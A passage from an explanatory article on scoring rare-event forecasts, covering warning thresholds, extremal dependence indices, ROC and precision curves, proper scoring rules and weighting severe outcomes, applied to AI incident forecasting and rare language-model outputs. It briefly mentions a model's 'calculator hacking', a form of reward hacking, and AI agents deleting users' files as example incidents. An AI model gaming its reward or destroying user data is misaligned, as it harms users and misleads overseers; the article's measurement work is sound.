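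The invented record with five forecast probabilities, used earlier to show how groups merge, shows the effect. Its 1,000 cases also contain 10 incidents.

| Warn at or above | Warnings | Hits | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Peirce | Heidke | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.035 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 12.5% |
| 3% | 120 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.115 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 5% |
| 1% | 300 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.294 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 3% |
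| 0.3% | 600 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.597 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

The Peirce score is highest for a policy that warns about 300 systems and catches 9 incidents, while the Heidke score is highest for one that warns about 40 systems and catches 5. The right choice depends on how much harm misses and false alarms cause, and neither formula takes that harm as an input.

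The two scores also favour different warning thresholds in real forecasts. Ebert and Milne discuss a method that predicts avalanches by finding the past days most like today and issuing a warning if at least k of them had an avalanche. In Swiss data, where avalanches occurred on 7% of days, the Peirce score was best at k = 2 and the Heidke score at k = 3. In Scottish data, where the figure was 20%, the best values were k = 3 and k = 5 respectively. At least 70% of the Swiss warnings were false alarms, whatever the value of k. Ebert and Milne accept that the Peirce score encourages more warnings than the Heidke score, and regard this as a consequence of penalising misses.

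However, warning at random does not help. *Verification of Rare Extreme Events* (Stephenson, Casati and Wilson, 2004) lists how each score changes when a forecaster adds or withdraws warnings at random. The Peirce score moves closer to zero either way. The percentage correct improves when the forecaster withdraws warnings, as it would have for Finley, whose warnings were more often false alarms than hits.

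A warning's value also depends on how much it covers. In 1887 the head of the Signal Corps, Adolphus Greely, remarked that a tornado's track was tiny compared with the state where it occurred. He believed that a warning for a whole county would do more harm than the tornado, even if the warning was certain to be right. As Ebert and Milne describe the trade-off, a warning for a large region tells people little, while dividing the region makes the event rarer in each part and false alarms more common. A warning that "some AI system" will fail next month likewise tells people little, because it covers so many systems.

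### When more extreme events are harder to catch

Another objection to the Peirce score is that it can fall towards zero as the event becomes rarer. In *The extreme dependency score*, Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) examined 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland from 1998 to 2003. They defined the event as rainfall above some amount and raised that amount step by step, each time adjusting the warning threshold to produce as many warnings as there were events. The Peirce, Heidke and threat scores all fell towards zero.

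When there are as many warnings as events, the false alarm rate is at most about the base rate. It therefore shrinks to zero as events get rarer, and the Peirce score becomes nearly equal to the hit rate, H. The threat score equals H ÷ (2 − H), so both scores fall to zero if the hit rate does. In principle the hit rate could level off above zero, but Stephenson and colleagues knew of no weather forecasting system in which it had.

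The odds ratio rose over the same range, which would suggest that extreme rain was easier to forecast. An evaluator could reach either conclusion by choosing the score.

If the same event becomes less common but C's warning sign keeps working equally well, the Peirce score stays the same. Raising the threshold from 5 mm of rain to 15 mm changes the event, and heavier rain may be harder to predict, so the score may fall. The comparable change for AI incidents is moving from any incident to serious incidents and then to disasters. A forecaster whose Peirce score falls across these levels may still do much better than chance at each one.

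To measure this, Stephenson and colleagues looked at how fast the hit rate falls as events become rarer. For random warnings, it falls in proportion to the base rate, so a tenfold drop in the base rate cuts the hit rate by 90%. Their estimated exponents imply that the same drop would cut the hit rate by 38% for the Met Office forecasts for Eskdalemuir, and by 67% for the simple rule that the next six hours will be like the last six.

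The extreme dependency score (EDS) turns this rate of decline into a number. With p as the base rate,

EDS = 2 ln(p) ÷ ln(p × H) − 1.

Random warnings score 0 on the EDS if they are issued as often as the events occur, and perfect warnings score 1. As the rain at Eskdalemuir became more extreme, the EDS settled at about 0.65 for the Met Office and 0.35 for the simple rule.

### Repairing the extreme dependency score

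False alarms do not appear in the EDS formula. A forecaster who warns about all 1,000 systems has a hit rate of 1 and therefore a perfect EDS of 1, while C gets 0.80. Stephenson and colleagues recognised that a forecasting system could have a good EDS and still warn far too often, so they advised evaluators to report the ratio of warnings to events alongside the EDS.

Ferro and Stephenson, in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, found that the EDS also changes with the base rate even when the forecaster's performance does not. In their example, a forecaster with a hit rate of 0.55 and a false alarm rate of 0.05 has an EDS of 0.59 when the base rate is 10%, but only 0.34 when it is 30%. The symmetric extreme dependency score, an earlier attempt to fix the EDS, still depends on the base rate, but it falls only from 0.59 to 0.56 in the same example.

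Ferro and Stephenson's solution uses the fact that, when warnings are as frequent as events, the false alarm rate is close to the base rate for rare events. They replaced p with F, which gives the extremal dependence index:

EDI = (ln F − ln H) ÷ (ln F + ln H).

A second version, the symmetric extremal dependence index, gives the same result if the evaluator swaps the labels "event" and "non-event":

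SEDI = [ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)] ÷ [ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)].

The EDI and SEDI both run from −1 to 1, and random warnings score 0. Because they depend only on the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, a change in the base rate alone does not affect them. In Ferro and Stephenson's example, the EDI is 0.67 and the SEDI is 0.71 at both base rates. They are 0.70 and 0.74 for C's warnings, and 0.72 and 0.75 for Finley's.

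These figures for C and Finley need a serious caveat, because both issued more warnings than there were events. Ferro and Stephenson say that evaluators should first recalibrate the forecasts so that the two numbers match, because otherwise the index may not approach a meaningful value as events get rarer. Finley issued 100 warnings for 51 tornadoes, and nobody can now tell which 51 he was surest of. C issued 60 warnings for 10 incidents and gave all 60 systems the same forecast, so the only way to cut the warnings to 10 is to pick them at random. About one of those 10 would be a hit, giving a hit rate of 0.10 and a false alarm rate of 0.009, and the EDI would fall from 0.70 to 0.34.

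The gap arises because each EDI value corresponds to a curve on which the hit rate falls smoothly as the forecaster issues fewer warnings. On the curve for 0.70, a forecaster who cut the false alarm rate to 1% would still catch 45% of incidents. C can't follow that curve because the warning sign doesn't distinguish among the 60 flagged systems, so at a false alarm rate of 1%, C would catch about 11% of incidents.

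Zero counts in the table also cause problems. The SEDI is undefined if any of the four counts is zero. If only the number of misses is zero, the EDI takes its maximum value of 1, however many false alarms there were. Zero counts are common when there are few events. With three incidents and a true hit rate of 60%, the forecaster has a 28% chance of catching either all of them or none.

The extremal indices are therefore most useful to an evaluator who has detailed forecasts and a long record, and wants to know whether the forecasts remain skillful as the definition of the event becomes more extreme. They are less suited to a single table of warnings about a few AI incidents.

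### From one threshold to all of them

All the scores so far depend on where the forecaster or the team sets the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the results for every threshold. The evaluator starts with a threshold so high that nothing triggers a warning, lowers it step by step, and plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate each time. The curve runs from the bottom left corner (no warnings) to the top right (warnings for everything). Random warnings lie on the diagonal between these corners, and the Peirce score is the height of a point above that diagonal.

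The five rows of the threshold table above give five points on such a curve. The area under it is 0.84, which is the chance that a random system with an incident ranks above a random system without one. C's curve has only one point between the corners, at a false alarm rate of 0.055 and a hit rate of 0.60. With a single point, the area is (1 + Peirce score) ÷ 2, which is 0.77 for C.

Only the order of the forecasts affects the curve, so an evaluator can draw one for someone who ranks systems without giving probabilities. For the same reason, D has the same area as C despite exaggerating its forecasts, and A and B both have an area of 0.50. Ferro and Stephenson explain the curve as a measure of potential performance, whereas a single table shows actual performance at one threshold. A forecaster can't improve the area by moving the threshold, because the area already takes every threshold into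 account.

Including every threshold is also a weakness when incidents are rare. In the record with five probabilities, 78% of the area lies to the right of the point where the team inspects 300 of the 1,000 systems. A team with time to inspect only 50 would care about just a narrow strip at the left edge, which contributes very little to the 0.84.

The precision-recall curve shows that strip in more detail. It plots precision against the hit rate, which machine-learning researchers call recall. For the same record, precision is 12.5% at a hit rate of 0.50, 5% at 0.60 and 3% at 0.90. Random warnings have a precision equal to the base rate, here 1%, so the level to beat is a flat line at 1% instead of the ROC curve's diagonal. The fall from 12.5% to 3% shows the team how many more inspections would be wasted to get the extra hits, while the ROC curve rises steeply over the same stretch and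 looks encouraging.

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the forecaster:

precision = p × H ÷ [p × H + (1 − p) × F].

If incidents became ten times rarer and the ranking worked as well as before, the ROC curve would stay the same, but the precision of the top 40 warnings would drop from 12.5% to 1.4%. Evaluators should therefore not compare precision-recall curves from sets of cases with different base rates.

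### Reading C's numbers

The table below gives C's results for warnings at 10%, and what they would be if incidents were ten times rarer and the warning sign worked equally well. The last column is for an invented forecaster who warns about 460 of the original 1,000 systems and catches all 10 incidents.

| | C | C, incidents ten times rarer | 460 warnings, 10 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
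| False alarm rate | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.455 |
| Peirce score | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| EDI | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 10% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

A hit rate of 0.6 means that inspecting the flagged systems would find 6 in 10 incidents. It doesn't measure how many systems a team would have to inspect, and anyone can raise it to 1 by warning about every system.

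C's false alarm rate is 0.055, so it gives no warning for about 94% of quiet systems. But 90% of its warnings are false, because there are so many quiet systems that 5.5% of them far outnumber the incidents. Readers often confuse the false alarm rate with the share of warnings that are false, which weather forecasters call the false alarm *ratio*. Finley's false alarm rate was 2.6% and his false alarm ratio was 72%.

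The Peirce score and the area show that C's warnings contain information about which systems will fail. Neither measure distinguishes C from the forecaster who issued 460 warnings, although acting on those warnings would take 400 more inspections to catch 4 more incidents. The EDI ranks the forecaster with 460 warnings higher, because it gives the maximum score to any record with no misses.

Precision is the only one of the six that changes with the base rate, and it determines the team's workload. The team inspects 10 systems for each incident it finds when the base rate is 1%, and about 92 when it is 0.1%. A developer who reported only the other five numbers could truthfully describe the warning system as unchanged while it became almost useless to the people acting on it. Precision does not account for misses, so a forecaster who issued only one warning all year would have a precision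 of 100% if that warning was correct, however many incidents they missed.

A published evaluation should therefore give all four counts. With these counts, readers can calculate any of these scores except the full curves, and can use the formula above to find the precision at a different base rate.

### Thresholds that collapse

Developers often choose the warning threshold that scores best on past data. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) shows that with several popular scores, this threshold rises as events get rarer, until the system hardly ever warns. The simulations drew risk scores between 0 and 1 from two fixed distributions, one for events and one for non-events, and varied the base rate from 1% down to one in a million. For a moderately good forecaster, the threshold with the best F1 score ranged from 0.55 to 0.99.

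The same thing happened with a model of consumer credit defaults. About 6.6% of borrowers in the test data defaulted, and Nikolopoulos removed defaults at random to create versions with rates as low as 0.1%. The best threshold for F1 ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 across these versions, even though the model's forecasts stayed the same.

Nikolopoulos proposes "rare-event-stable" metrics, whose best threshold does not depend on the base rate. The main one is

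M = H ÷ (α × F + 1 − α),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the institution chooses. A higher α penalises false alarms more. The Peirce score, which medical researchers call Youden's J, also counts as stable, but Nikolopoulos objects that users cannot adjust its balance between misses and false alarms.

Whether the shift in thresholds is a fault depends on how much harm a miss does. The simulated scores stay the same while events become rarer, so a given score means less risk. In the moderate case, a score of 0.6 means a 24% chance of an event when the base rate is 1%, and a 0.003% chance when it is one in a million. If a miss does the same harm as before, raising the threshold is the correct response. Nikolopoulos acknowledges this, but assumes that the harm from a miss grows as events get rarer, roughly in proportion to 1/p.

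Whether C's warnings are still worth acting on when incidents become rarer depends on this assumption. Suppose an inspection costs 1 unit and catching an incident saves 20. At a 10% risk, each inspection saves 2 units on average and is worth doing. If incidents become ten times rarer, the flagged systems have a risk of 1.1% and each inspection saves only 0.22 units, so the team should stop inspecting unless each incident has also become more than about 4.6 times as costly. If that cost grows in proportion to 1/p, it rises tenfold and the inspections are still worth doing. The Peirce score has the same assumption built in, since one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms at a base rate of 1% and as much as 999 at 0.1%.

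Nikolopoulos gives examples where costs might grow like this, such as defaults in supposedly safe loan portfolios, which attract regulators' attention however rare they are. A first serious failure in an AI system that everyone believed safe might have a similar effect. But the assumption is hard to defend for many AI incidents. An agent that deletes a user's files does the same damage whether this happens once in a thousand sessions or once in a million.

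The new metric's thresholds are also less stable than its name suggests. In the credit data, their standard deviation was 35% to 52% of their average, compared with 34% for F1. Nikolopoulos replies that the thresholds are low, mostly between 1% and 5%, so this variation hardly affects the number of cases to review. But it can when most forecasts are small. In the record with five probabilities, raising the threshold from 1% to 3% cuts the number of warnings from 300 to 120.

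A more basic problem is that M makes no allowance for chance. Someone who warns about everything has H = F = 1, so M = 1 whatever α is. That is higher than C's score for any α below about 0.42. Nikolopoulos's own formula sets α at about 0.05 when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. C's warnings then score 0.63, so a team that followed the metric would inspect all 1,000 systems.

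## Choosing a score that registers errors in very small probabilities

A safety team that issues a warning only when a forecast reaches 10% treats forecasts of 1% and 0.1% alike, although the first implies ten times as many incidents. The Brier score uses the stated probabilities, but it still gives these two forecasts nearly the same score.

| Forecast | Brier, incident | Brier, no incident | Log, incident | Log, no incident |
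|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.105 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.00000001 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

If an incident happens, a forecaster who said 0.1% instead of 1% loses an extra 0.018 on the Brier score and an extra 2.3 on the log score. Every further tenfold drop in the forecast adds another 2.3 to the log score loss.

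The choice of score changes the results for the four forecasters in the 1,000-case example. Skill is measured against B.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Brier skill | Log score | Log skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always 0% | 0.0100 | −0.01 | infinite | minus infinity |
| B, always 1% | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.0560 | 0 |
| C, 10% or 0.43% | 0.0094 | 0.05 | 0.0453 | 0.19 |
| D, 50% or 2% | 0.0192 | −0.94 | 0.0761 | −0.36 |

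C's score is 5% lower than B's on the Brier score and 19% lower on the log score. A nearly ties with B on the Brier score but comes last on the log score. The log score also registers OpenAI's 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, which barely changed the Brier score. If each response is a case, that forecast has a log score of 0.0039, which is 23% higher than the 0.0032 for the true rate. Luck also affects the log score more, so a wider gap is not necessarily stronger evidence.

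### Where each score puts its weight

Both scores are proper. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, explain how they can still disagree so much. Imagine a team that warns whenever the forecast is above a threshold t, and charge it 1 − t for each miss and t for each false alarm. With these charges, a warning is worthwhile exactly when the true risk is above t. Now repeat this for every threshold between 0 and 1, multiply the charges at each one by a weight ω(t), and add them up. For a forecast f, the total is

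- the integral from f to 1 of (1 − t) × ω(t) dt, if the event happens
- the integral from 0 to f of t × ω(t) dt, if it does not.

Any nonnegative weights produce a proper score, and essentially every proper score has this form. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, and a weight of 1/[t(1 − t)] gives the log score.

Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% lead to different decisions only at thresholds between those two values. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so this range, which is 0.9% of the scale, gets 0.9% of the weight. The log score gives a threshold of 0.5% about 50 times the weight it gives a threshold of 50%. A team would use a threshold of 0.5% if it thought a miss was 199 times as bad as a false alarm, so choosing the log score gives much more weight to the decisions of teams with priorities like these.

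Buja and colleagues, who study scores as tools for fitting statistical models, warn that a model fitted to do well at both extremes of the scale can do badly at both. They recommend concentrating a score's weight around the thresholds at which people will act.

The two scores also differ in how they treat overestimates and underestimates. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) proves that the expected Brier score is the same for equal errors in either direction, while the log score gives a smaller expected penalty to the error towards more uncertainty. If the true risk is 1%, forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% both miss by 0.9 percentage points. Compared with a forecast of 1%, the low forecast raises the expected log penalty by 0.0141 and the high one by only 0.0026.

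The log score does not always favour caution about rare events, because it can penalise an overestimate more than an underestimate that is wrong by the same factor. If the true probability is 1%, a forecast of 10% is ten times too high and receives a penalty of 0.071, five times the penalty for a forecast of 0.1%, which is ten times too low.

### The dispute over infinite penalties

A single incident would have been enough to make A's log score infinite.

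*The problem with the Brier score* defends this result and urges meteorologists to replace the Brier score with scores based on likelihood, the probability that the forecasts gave to the whole record of outcomes. The log score is one of these, because a forecaster's log scores add up to minus the logarithm of the likelihood. C's total is 10.7 lower than B's, so C's forecasts gave the actual record about 43,000 times the probability that B's did. A's forecasts gave it a probability of zero. On this view, an infinite penalty is appropriate. A developer who believed A would have had no reason to take any precautions, and a single incident proves A's forecasts wrong.

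McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, also argues for the log score because it is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. This argument has little force here, because with only two possible outcomes the Brier score has the same property. Its penalty is always the squared difference between 1 and the probability of what happened. The argument would matter if forecasters had to divide their probability among three or more outcomes, such as no incident, a minor one and a serious one.

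The opposing worry is that one case can outweigh an otherwise good record. Serafini and colleagues note that likelihood comparisons have no upper limit, so a few observations can have too much influence. Suppose C had said "one in 100 million" instead of 0.43% for one of the unflagged systems that had an incident. This would add 13.0 to C's total, more than its lead over B. If C had said 0%, its score would be infinite, worse than that of someone who says 50% every time. Mistakes in the incident data have a similar effect. If an editor wrongly blames a system for an incident, this adds 11.5 to the total of a forecaster who gave that system a risk of 0.001%.

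Serafini and colleagues suggest the log score for public alarms, where false certainty could lead to deaths, and the Brier score for tasks where overconfidence is less dangerous. Their reasoning favours the log score for serious AI incidents, provided that someone has checked the outcomes carefully and that people who enter 0% mean it literally. Some probably mean only "very unlikely". *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), which predicts people's skill from the reasons they write for their forecasts, notes that forecasts of exactly 0% and 100% are not uncommon in its data and would need adjusting before log scoring.

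### What floors, caps and smoothing do to honesty

The simplest adjustment is to set a floor, for example by raising every forecast below 0.1% to 0.1% before calculating the log score. Forecasters still can't gain by reporting a probability they don't believe, but one who believes the risk is 0.05% loses nothing by reporting 0%. In the terms of Buja and colleagues, the floor sets the weight to zero at all thresholds below 0.1%, whereas a score must have some weight across the whole range to make the honest forecast the only best one. A floor therefore gives forecasters no credit for distinguishing a risk of 0.05% from one of 0.001%.

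The choice of floor can also change the ranking. A scores 0.0701 with a floor of 0.1%, which beats D's 0.0761, but 0.0922 with a floor of 0.01%, which loses to D. An evaluator who picks the floor after seeing the outcomes can therefore choose whether A or D comes last.

Capping the penalty does more harm than capping the forecast. Suppose the evaluator limits the penalty for any missed incident to 6.9, the usual penalty for a 0.1% forecast. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.2% then has an expected penalty of 0.0144 for reporting 0.2% and 0.0138 for reporting 0%. Anyone who believes the risk is below about 0.27% does best by forecasting 0%. The cap makes the score improper because forecasters can improve their expected score by understating the small risks that the evaluator wanted to measure.

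Smoothing has a milder version of this fault. An evaluator might replace each forecast f with 0.998 × f + 0.001, which keeps it between 0.1% and 99.9%. A forecaster who believes the risk is 1% will want the smoothed number to be 1%, so they will report 0.90%. One who believes it is 0.1% or less will report 0%. Keeping the formula secret would stop forecasters from adjusting to it, but those who happened to understate small risks would still gain.

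If forecasters can see the rule, a floor is the best of the three options. The forecasting form can reject any lower probability, so everyone knows which number the evaluator will score.

### Scoring estimates against a known probability

Researchers can sometimes measure the true probability of a rare event and score an estimate against that probability instead of a single outcome. Wu and Hilton (2024) did this at the Alignment Research Center in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tested ways to estimate how often a small language model would produce a particular token (a word or piece of a word) in response to random input.

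The experiment used three models and eight kinds of input. For each combination, the researchers ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs and took the share that produced each token as its true probability. They selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs, so simple sampling would be unlikely to produce a given token even once.

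Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If p is the true probability and q is the estimate,

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. If the estimate is ten times too low, p/q is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7. If it is ten times too high, p/q is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. The imbalance grows quickly with the size of the error. Even an estimate a thousand times too high has a loss of 5.9, which is less than the loss for one ten times too low.

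Wu and Hilton chose this loss partly because it depends only on the ratio p/q, so a tenfold error counts the same for a one-in-a-billion token as for a one-in-100,000 token. With squared error, the same tenfold error would count 100 million times as much for the more common token, and the most common tokens would determine the result.

The Itakura–Saito loss is also proper. Suppose a token's probability is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in 100,000. The expected loss is lowest when the estimate is the average of the two, about one in 200,000, which is also how often the token should be expected to appear. An alternative loss, the squared difference between the logarithms of p and q, is not proper. In this example, the estimate that minimizes it is one in 10 million, 50 times lower than the average. Wu and Hilton also reported results with this alternative as a check, and the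 average ranking of their methods stayed the same.

Wu and Hilton's main difficulty was again that many methods returned estimates of exactly 0, for which the loss has no finite value. They therefore replaced each estimate x with a × x^c + b, and chose a, b and c to minimize the loss. To avoid overstating the methods' accuracy, they scored each token using values of a, b and c fitted to the other tokens.

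### A loss that stays finite at zero

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that this repair uses the true probabilities to improve the estimates before scoring them. Nobody using the methods on a real problem would have those probabilities. Their alternative, the shifted-power loss, changes the weight function and leaves the estimates alone. The weight is

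ω(t) = (t + ε)^(−α),

and the loss is the integral, between the truth and the estimate, of the distance from the truth multiplied by this weight. If ε is 0, the weight becomes infinite at t = 0. With a small positive ε it reaches only ε^(−α), so an estimate of 0 gets a finite loss.

The exponent α controls how the loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates. The penalties below are for a very small ε and use Parulekar and Liu's scaling, which makes them the same for every true probability.

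| α | Related score | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Squared error, as in the Brier score | 0.4 | 40.5 |
| 1 | Log score, for small probabilities | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | None of these | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito loss | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | None of these | 40.5 | 0.4 |

An overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor receive equal penalties only when α is 1.5. The two common forecast scores, Brier and log, both penalize overestimates more.

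A further setting, γ, gives rarer events extra weight in the average. At a given relative error, an event that is ten times rarer counts 10^γ times as much. Parulekar and Liu suggest different settings for different purposes:

| Purpose | α | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing methods without favouring either error | 1.5 | 0 |
| Overseeing the safety of a product | 1.7–2.2 | 0 |
| Testing performance on the rarest events | 1.5–2.5 | 0.5–1 |
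| Auditing catastrophic risk | 3–6 | 1–2 |

The paper's rule of thumb is to set ε to 1% of the smallest true probability, divided by the largest error ratio of interest. With probabilities down to one in a billion and errors up to tenfold, ε would be 10⁻¹². The loss for an estimate of 0 is then finite, but a single such estimate could still dominate an average over hundreds of tokens. When α is 2, the loss is about 990 if the token's true probability is one in a billion, and about 10 million if it is one in 100,000.

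The treatment of zeros had a large effect on the results. Wu and Hilton had found that methods that search for inputs producing the token beat quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), which extrapolates from the model's internal activity. On one set of inputs, made of capitalised fragments of Python code, the two search methods had losses of 2.1 and 2.3 with the largest model, and QLD had 2.5. With the shifted-power loss and α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu got 561 and 1,167 for the search methods and 91 for QLD. The search methods often returned zeros, and no fitted formula now hid them. (Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug in the QLD software, which accounts for some of the change.)

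The ranking of the two best methods depended on α. Parulekar and Liu's new method has little overall bias, but its errors vary more from token to token. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. With α = 1.5, the new method scored better on two of the three models and roughly the same as QLD on the third. With α = 2, QLD scored better because its high estimates avoided the heavy penalty for underestimates.

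Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on how it will be used, and that overestimates are more acceptable in an audit of catastrophic risk. That is reasonable if the auditor sets α beforehand. Otherwise a developer could choose between the two rankings by changing α.

These losses require a known true probability, and even the laboratory values are uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a relative standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that losses for the rarest tokens partly reflect this noise, and that raising γ increases its influence.

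For most real incidents there is no such measurement at all. An evaluator can find out whether an AI system caused a serious injury in March, but cannot rerun March four billion times to learn how likely the injury was. (Developers can get closer for misbehaviour that they can count across millions of conversations.)

### Using outcomes alone

The Itakura–Saito loss does have a version that needs only outcomes. Rewrite it as

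p/q + ln q − ln p − 1.

The last two terms do not depend on the estimate, so dropping them leaves the comparison between forecasters unchanged. The unknown p now appears only in p/q. Let y be the outcome, 1 or 0. The average value of y is p, so replacing p with y gives a score with the right expected value:

score = y/q + ln q.

The expected score is p/q + ln q. Its slope with respect to q, (q − p)/q², is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The expected score is therefore lowest at q = p, so the score is proper. The general formula of Buja and colleagues gives the same result with a weight of 1/t².

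The drawback is that this score is extremely sensitive to single events. An incident after a 1% forecast scores 100 − 4.6 = 95.4, and one after a 0.1% forecast scores 993. A forecaster who gives 0.01% to each of 1,000 systems averages −9.21 if there are no incidents and 0.79 if there is one.

Comparisons between forecasters also become less stable. If one more of the unflagged systems in the 1,000-case example had an incident, making 11 in total, C's lead over B would shrink by 2% on the Brier score, 8% on the log score and 20% on this one.

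Quiet periods create another problem, because the reward for low forecasts has no limit. In a month without incidents, someone who says "one in a billion" beats someone who says "one in a million" by 6.9 points per case, and a forecast of 0% would earn minus infinity, the best possible score. Buja and colleagues, writing in 2005, knew of no proposed proper score with this defect. Honest forecasts still have the best expected score, but a reckless forecaster could come out ahead over a short record. Scores below zero also rule out the usual skill score, so an evaluator would have to report differences between scores instead.

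Parulekar and Liu's shift can remove both infinities from an outcome score. Putting the weight 1/(t + ε), which is their weight with α = 1, into the formula of Buja and colleagues gives these penalties for a forecast f:

- (1 + ε) × ln[(1 + ε)/(f + ε)] − (1 − f), if the event happens
- f − ε × ln[(f + ε)/ε], if it does not.

With ε = 0.1%, a forecaster who says 0% loses 5.9 if an incident happens and nothing if it doesn't. For forecasts well above ε, the score is close to the log score, apart from a constant in the penalty for incidents. Below ε, it flattens out. Unlike a floor, it still rewards forecasters for distinguishing 0.05% from 0.001%, and it doesn't give them a reason to say 0% when they don't believe it, as a cap on the penalty would.

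| Forecaster | Log score | y/q + ln q | Shifted score, ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always 0% | infinite | infinite | 0.0592 |
| B, always 1% | 0.0560 | −3.61 | 0.0428 |
| C, 10% or 0.43% | 0.0453 | −4.27 | 0.0330 |
| D, 50% or 2% | 0.0761 | −3.51 | 0.0552 |

C's skill against B is 0.23 on the shifted score, slightly higher than on the log score. A scores badly, but more cases could still change its result. The evaluator has to publish ε before the forecasts arrive because the choice of ε, like the choice of a floor, can affect the ranking. For example, with ε = 1%, A would rank ahead of D.

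## Giving severe outcomes more weight without rewarding alarmism

The Brier score, the log score and the shifted score all record an incident as a 1, whether an AI agent deleted some lecture notes or shut down a hospital. People who worry mainly about disasters often respond by judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this favours forecasters who always predict disaster.

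### Judging forecasters by the disasters that happened

In 2009 an earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy killed 309 people. A group of seismologists went on trial in 2011 for failing to warn the public, despite protests from scientists around the world. In October 2012 the court convicted six scientists and the deputy head of Italy's civil protection department of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in November 2015 but upheld the official's sentence, which had by then been reduced to two years.

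Suppose the risk of a large earthquake in any given week was 0.1%. About 999 of every 1,000 weeks would then pass without one. But forecasters are put on trial only after an earthquake, as happened at L'Aquila. A seismologist who had raised the alarm every week would have looked prescient there, despite all the false alarms.

Lerch and colleagues reproduce the problem in a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a signal and noise, both drawn from normal distributions with a mean of 0. The signal has a variance of 1/3 and the noise has a variance of 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster sees the signal and gives it as the forecast. The "unconditional" forecaster always forecasts 0, the long-run average. The "extremist" sees the signal but adds 2.5 to it. The table gives each forecaster's average squared error over all 10,000 outcomes and over only the highest 5% of them.

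| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist has ten times the perfect forecaster's error overall, yet wins on the extreme outcomes. Most of those outcomes combined a high signal with a lot of unpredictable upward noise. When the outcome is 2, for example, the signal averages only 0.67, so the perfect forecast is too low by 1.33 on average, while the extremist's is too high by 1.17. If the signal is strong and the noise weak, the perfect forecaster wins on the extremes as well, so the problem is worst for events that are hard to predict.

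This problem also appears in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they scored only the most extreme tenth of quarters, the model that had done best overall scored worse than the simplest one. All four models also appeared to predict inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter, which is implausible.

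In the 1,000-case example, scoring only the 10 incidents ranks the forecasters by how much risk they claimed. The average squared error is 1.00 for A, 0.98 for B, 0.88 for C and 0.53 for D. Someone who said 100% for every system would get a perfect score of 0.

### Why weighting the outcomes makes a score improper

A milder approach keeps all the cases but multiplies the score by a larger number when an incident happens. This creates the same incentive. Suppose incidents count w times as much as quiet cases, and a forecaster believes that the probability of an incident is q. The expected Brier score for a forecast of f is

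w × q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f².

Its slope is zero when w × q(1 − f) = (1 − q)f, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating

f = w × q ÷ (w × q + 1 − q).

If incidents count ten times as much as non-incidents and a forecaster believes the risk is 1%, the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.99), or about 9.2%. That exaggerated forecast has an expected penalty of 0.091, compared with 0.098 for an honest 1%. The weight multiplies the odds by ten, which is a large distortion at every level of risk.

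| True belief | Best forecast if incidents count 10 times | Best forecast if incidents count 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 91.7% |

Switching to the log score does not help, because the same formula gives the best-scoring forecast. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof that any proper score becomes improper when the evaluator multiplies it by a weight that varies with the outcome. With a weight of ten, the four forecasters' totals are 100.0 for A, 98.1 for B, 88.8 for C and 67.3 for D, so D ranks first even though its forecasts are about five times too high.

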